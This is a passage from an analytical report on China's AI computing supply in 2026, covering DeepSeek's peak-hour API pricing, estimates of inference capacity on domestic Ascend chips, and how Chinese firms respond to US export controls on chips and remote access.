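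DeepSeek's prices show how hard it is to tell whether a price reflects scarcity or business strategy. The table gives the price in yuan of a million output tokens from V4 Pro, its largest model. The price in the first row is inferred from the size of the cut in May.

| Period in 2026 | Peak hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the May price cut | 24 | 24 |
| After the 75 per cent cut | 6 | 6 |
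| Plan announced in June | 12 | 6 |
| From 17 August | 27 | 13.5 |

Jiang (2026) reports in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek had called its May price cut permanent. Within three months, the peak price was 4.5 times the May price. But it was only an eighth above the implied price before the cut, and the off-peak price was well below that earlier price. The May price may have been too low to last.

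The timing of the surcharge is better evidence of a shortage. Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). A company with idle chips during those hours would have little reason to discourage use. DeepSeek itself attributed V4 Pro's limited throughput to scarce computing power.

The price increase affected agents most, because they send a lot of cached input, and the peak price of cached input for V4 Pro rose twelvefold, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens. From September, customers could avoid much of this increase by moving to V4.1 Flash, the smaller model with the very compact cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists V4.1 Flash's peak prices as $0.006 per million cached tokens, or about 0.04 yuan, and $1.20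 per million output tokens, less than a third of V4 Pro's $3.96. DeepSeek's pricing therefore gives customers a reason to run agents on the model that needs the least memory.

Cloud companies also raised prices. According to 凤凰网科技, Alibaba raised prices by 5 to 34 per cent in March, Baidu by 5 to 30 per cent, and Tencent by 5 per cent in April. The outlet estimates that supply fell short of demand by about half. But Amazon's cloud raised prices by 15 per cent and Google's raised some by as much as 100 per cent, and neither company faces export controls on its own chips. Much of the increase in China may therefore reflect a worldwide shortage.

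Large internet companies are signing long-term contracts to secure computing power, according to 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. These contracts leave less computing power for smaller buyers. Beijing and Nanjing give small firms and researchers vouchers towards the cost of tokens or computing power, which helps them afford existing capacity but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

Companies have also tried to get more out of the chips they own. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) says new supply can't fill the shortage soon, and cites Mooncake, a serving system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and handles 75 per cent more requests on the same hardware. Some capacity is also idle. Xinhua puts the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4 per cent, but that figure covers all kinds of facilities, so the idle machines may be old, badly placed or unsuited to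 large models.

### How many of these tokens domestic chips could serve

No official count shows which chips produced China's tokens, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what domestic chips could do. It rests on these assumptions:

- 600,000 Ascend 910Cs serve users, about as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. All other domestic chips do other work.
- The chips run at 40 per cent of full load on average, because demand falls at night.
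- Users send four new input tokens for every output token.
- With DeepSeek-R1, each chip reaches the speeds Huawei measured in 2025.
- With V4.1 Flash, each chip does half as much as a 950DT does in DeepSeek's live service.

On R1, four input tokens and one output token take 4 ÷ 5,655 + 1 ÷ 1,943 seconds of a chip's time, or about 1.2 milliseconds. At 40 per cent load, one chip handles about 140 million tokens a day. The second row repeats the calculation for V4.1 Flash, and the third adds enough cached input to match DeepSeek's cache hit rate of 97.2 per cent.

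| Traffic | Trillion tokens a day | Compared with CCID's 175 trillion | Compared with CAICT's 500 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, all input new | 85 | 48% | 17% |
| V4.1 Flash, all input new | 180 | 103% | 36% |
| V4.1 Flash, 97.2% of input cached | 5,200 | 30 times | 10 times |

The last row can't describe the whole country, because companies with ten times the capacity they needed would have no reason to charge extra in the afternoon. Real traffic must use larger models, repeat less of its input, or include much more image and video work than that row assumes. The first two rows are more realistic, and they give a share between one sixth and 100%. The choice of model and the definition of a token affect the result more than any plausible error in the number of chips.

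Estimates of computing capacity give a narrower range for the share of inference done on domestic chips. A researcher cited by EconoTimes divides the AI computing capacity inside China into three roughly equal parts: Chinese-made chips, legally imported foreign chips, and smuggled chips. The researcher stressed that the smuggled part is especially uncertain. If every kind of chip did the same mix of work, domestic chips would do a third of the inference. If inference took half of the total capacity and companies used all their domestic chips for it, the share would be two-thirds.

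The official total is consistent with that division. If it is measured in 16-bit operations, a third of 2,185 exaflops is the computing power of about 910,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei and its Chinese competitors could plausibly have delivered that much by the middle of 2026.

A domestic share between one and two thirds would mean that Chinese chips already handle a large part of deployment, but that current services also depend on Nvidia chips that China may not be able to replace. This share excludes computing power rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that such rentals could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

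### Spending after the November rule

The US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, put those rentals at risk. Within two weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to move part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and services to domestic suppliers, according to Reuters sources cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move as much as half of its budget. None of the three had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

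Some of this money will go to chips that the companies design or back themselves. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, though one source expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its T-Head unit. ByteDance is spending more on its own designs and still buys from Huawei and Cambricon.

Buyers may not be able to get enough chips. Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, which would buy 110,000 Ascend 950s at $20,000 each. That is equal to a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Tencent is only one of the buyers. AsiaOne's sources say that domestic production already falls short of demand. The November rule also tightened the terms for foreign foundries, so TSMC has suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips and is generally steering the designers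 towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive accelerator.

Three of the sources forecast that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies will slow, and one forecasts that Tencent will spend less in 2027 than in 2026. This slowdown matters more for deployment than the change of supplier. If the companies spent the same amount and could get the chips, they might lose little inference capacity, since Bernstein estimated that an Ascend cluster pays for itself sooner than a GB200 cluster at Chinese prices. A lower total means that the companies expect to be unable to buy enough chips or see less reason to buy them.

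Alibaba's results show how abrupt the change could be. In the quarter from July to September, revenue from its AI cloud and computing services rose 53 per cent to nearly 61 billion yuan, and its capital spending rose 60 per cent, ABC News reports. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. That target covers training and running AI models, in China and abroad, so a cut would not affect Chinese users alone. Still, Wu's statement and Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth until 2028 are the most direct evidence so far that the controls may slow deployment.

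Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power. He expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and says these are improving very fast, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

The smaller developers depend more on chips abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026), citing The Information, reports that data centres outside China provided the vast majority of the Nvidia chips Moonshot used, and that the company has abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia.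 By late November, the hourly rental price of a B300 had fallen 7 per cent in less than a month, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the chip rule could push the release into 2027. One of The Business Times' sources says the delay also came partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is cheaper to serve than GLM-5.5. It builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

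These reports mostly concern future models. Companies can keep selling their current models and improve how they serve them. According to EconoTimes, Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that Chinese companies could still expand the use of existing AI in domestic industries even as the gap in frontier models grows. But a late model can slow deployment if customers need it for work that the old one does badly.

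### Training on domestic chips

Losing access to Nvidia's chips would matter less if companies could train well on domestic ones. In the best-known attempt, DeepSeek failed to train R2 on them, but other companies have succeeded. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, and the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on domestic hardware. Meituan sells LongCat 2.0 commercially, and Franzen lists its standard price as $2.95 per million output tokens, between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices for V4 Pro.

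A finished model shows that the chips can do the job, but not that they can do it economically. If a domestic card does 0.15 times the work of an Nvidia card, matching a 60-day training run on 10,000 Nvidia cards takes about 67,000 domestic cards, or 10,000 domestic cards running for 400 days. Training a large model also requires more reliability than inference, because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, while a group of chips serving users can restart after a fault and lose only a few minutes.

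Training on domestic chips also takes them away from inference, which they are better suited to. The 67,000 cards in the example could do as much inference as about 25,000 Nvidia cards, so each Nvidia card's worth of training they do displaces two and a half Nvidia cards' worth of inference. Alibaba has said that it will rely on Chinese-made chips to train its next model, according to EconoTimes, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to do the same with V5. If they do so before Huawei can make many more chips, export controls that mainly remove Nvidia chips from training will also reduce the number of domestic chips available to serve users.

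In reinforcement learning, a developer can compromise by using domestic chips to generate trial answers and Nvidia chips to adjust the weights, which suits the strengths of each. But the two kinds of chip must give nearly identical results for the same model, because small numerical differences can make training unstable. DeepSeek insists on software whose results match bit for bit, which helps with this problem as well as with finding faults.

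### State and military users

Government bodies and the armed forces may be least affected by the shortage. The main evidence is public purchase records, which are incomplete and rather old. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. Reuters reported in January 2024 that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had continued to buy Nvidia chips after the controls began, mostly in small batches. Small orders are hard to stop, and a buyer that needs only a few dozen chips can afford a smuggler's mark-up that a cloud company could not.

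The computing needed can also be modest. If a million officials each used a million new tokens a day, they would use a trillion in total. At the speeds in the R1 calculation above, that would take about 7,000 Ascend 910Cs, or just over 1 per cent of the assumed fleet. State bodies can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so they don't depend on a commercial service with peak prices. The Chinese government could also give them first claim on domestic chips, though purchase records don't show how often it does.

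Some state uses would need far more chips. Continuously analyzing video from millions of cameras, or running many agents to search for software flaws, could occupy as many chips as a big commercial service. Public records would not show secret orders, so the absence of large purchases from them is weak evidence that none took place.

### The missing comparison

Even if China's token use has grown severalfold, US export controls may have slowed that growth. No one can observe how much token use would have grown without the controls, so every estimate of the loss has to separate their effect from that of several other causes.

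Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases are the largest of these. Tao quotes the analyst Ma Jihua as saying that companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans. If the Chinese government had let in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, the companies could have served many more users in 2026. But earlier US controls had convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and without those controls it might have let the chips in. The lost capacity can therefore reasonably count as an effect of either government's policy.

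The controls may also have partly offset the loss they caused, because scarce memory gave DeepSeek a reason to design models with small caches. Companies abroad can now use those designs too. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have had more chips but less efficient models. However, Nvidia's customers elsewhere have also cut the cost of a token, so DeepSeek might have made many of these efficiency gains anyway.

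The price of Nvidia's chips is a better measure of chip supply than the price of tokens. Bernstein estimates that a GB200 costs three times as much in China as in the United States, a difference that reflects restrictions on supply, whichever government imposed them. In CAICT's comparison, tokens from Chinese models cost about a ninth as much as tokens from foreign models. These low prices are poor evidence that chips are plentiful, because the models differ in size and quality and the sellers may accept low profits.

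Open-weight models allow a better comparison because companies in several countries can serve the same model. If American providers sold V4 Pro at the same speed for much less than DeepSeek does, and without a peak surcharge, the price difference would reflect part of what scarce chips cost Chinese customers. The comparison is complicated by variation within China. In CAICT's tests, Chinese platforms serving the same model differed almost twofold in speed, and some outperformed the model's own developer. A useful test would need many providers in each country and would have to account for differences in software, electricity prices and profit margins.
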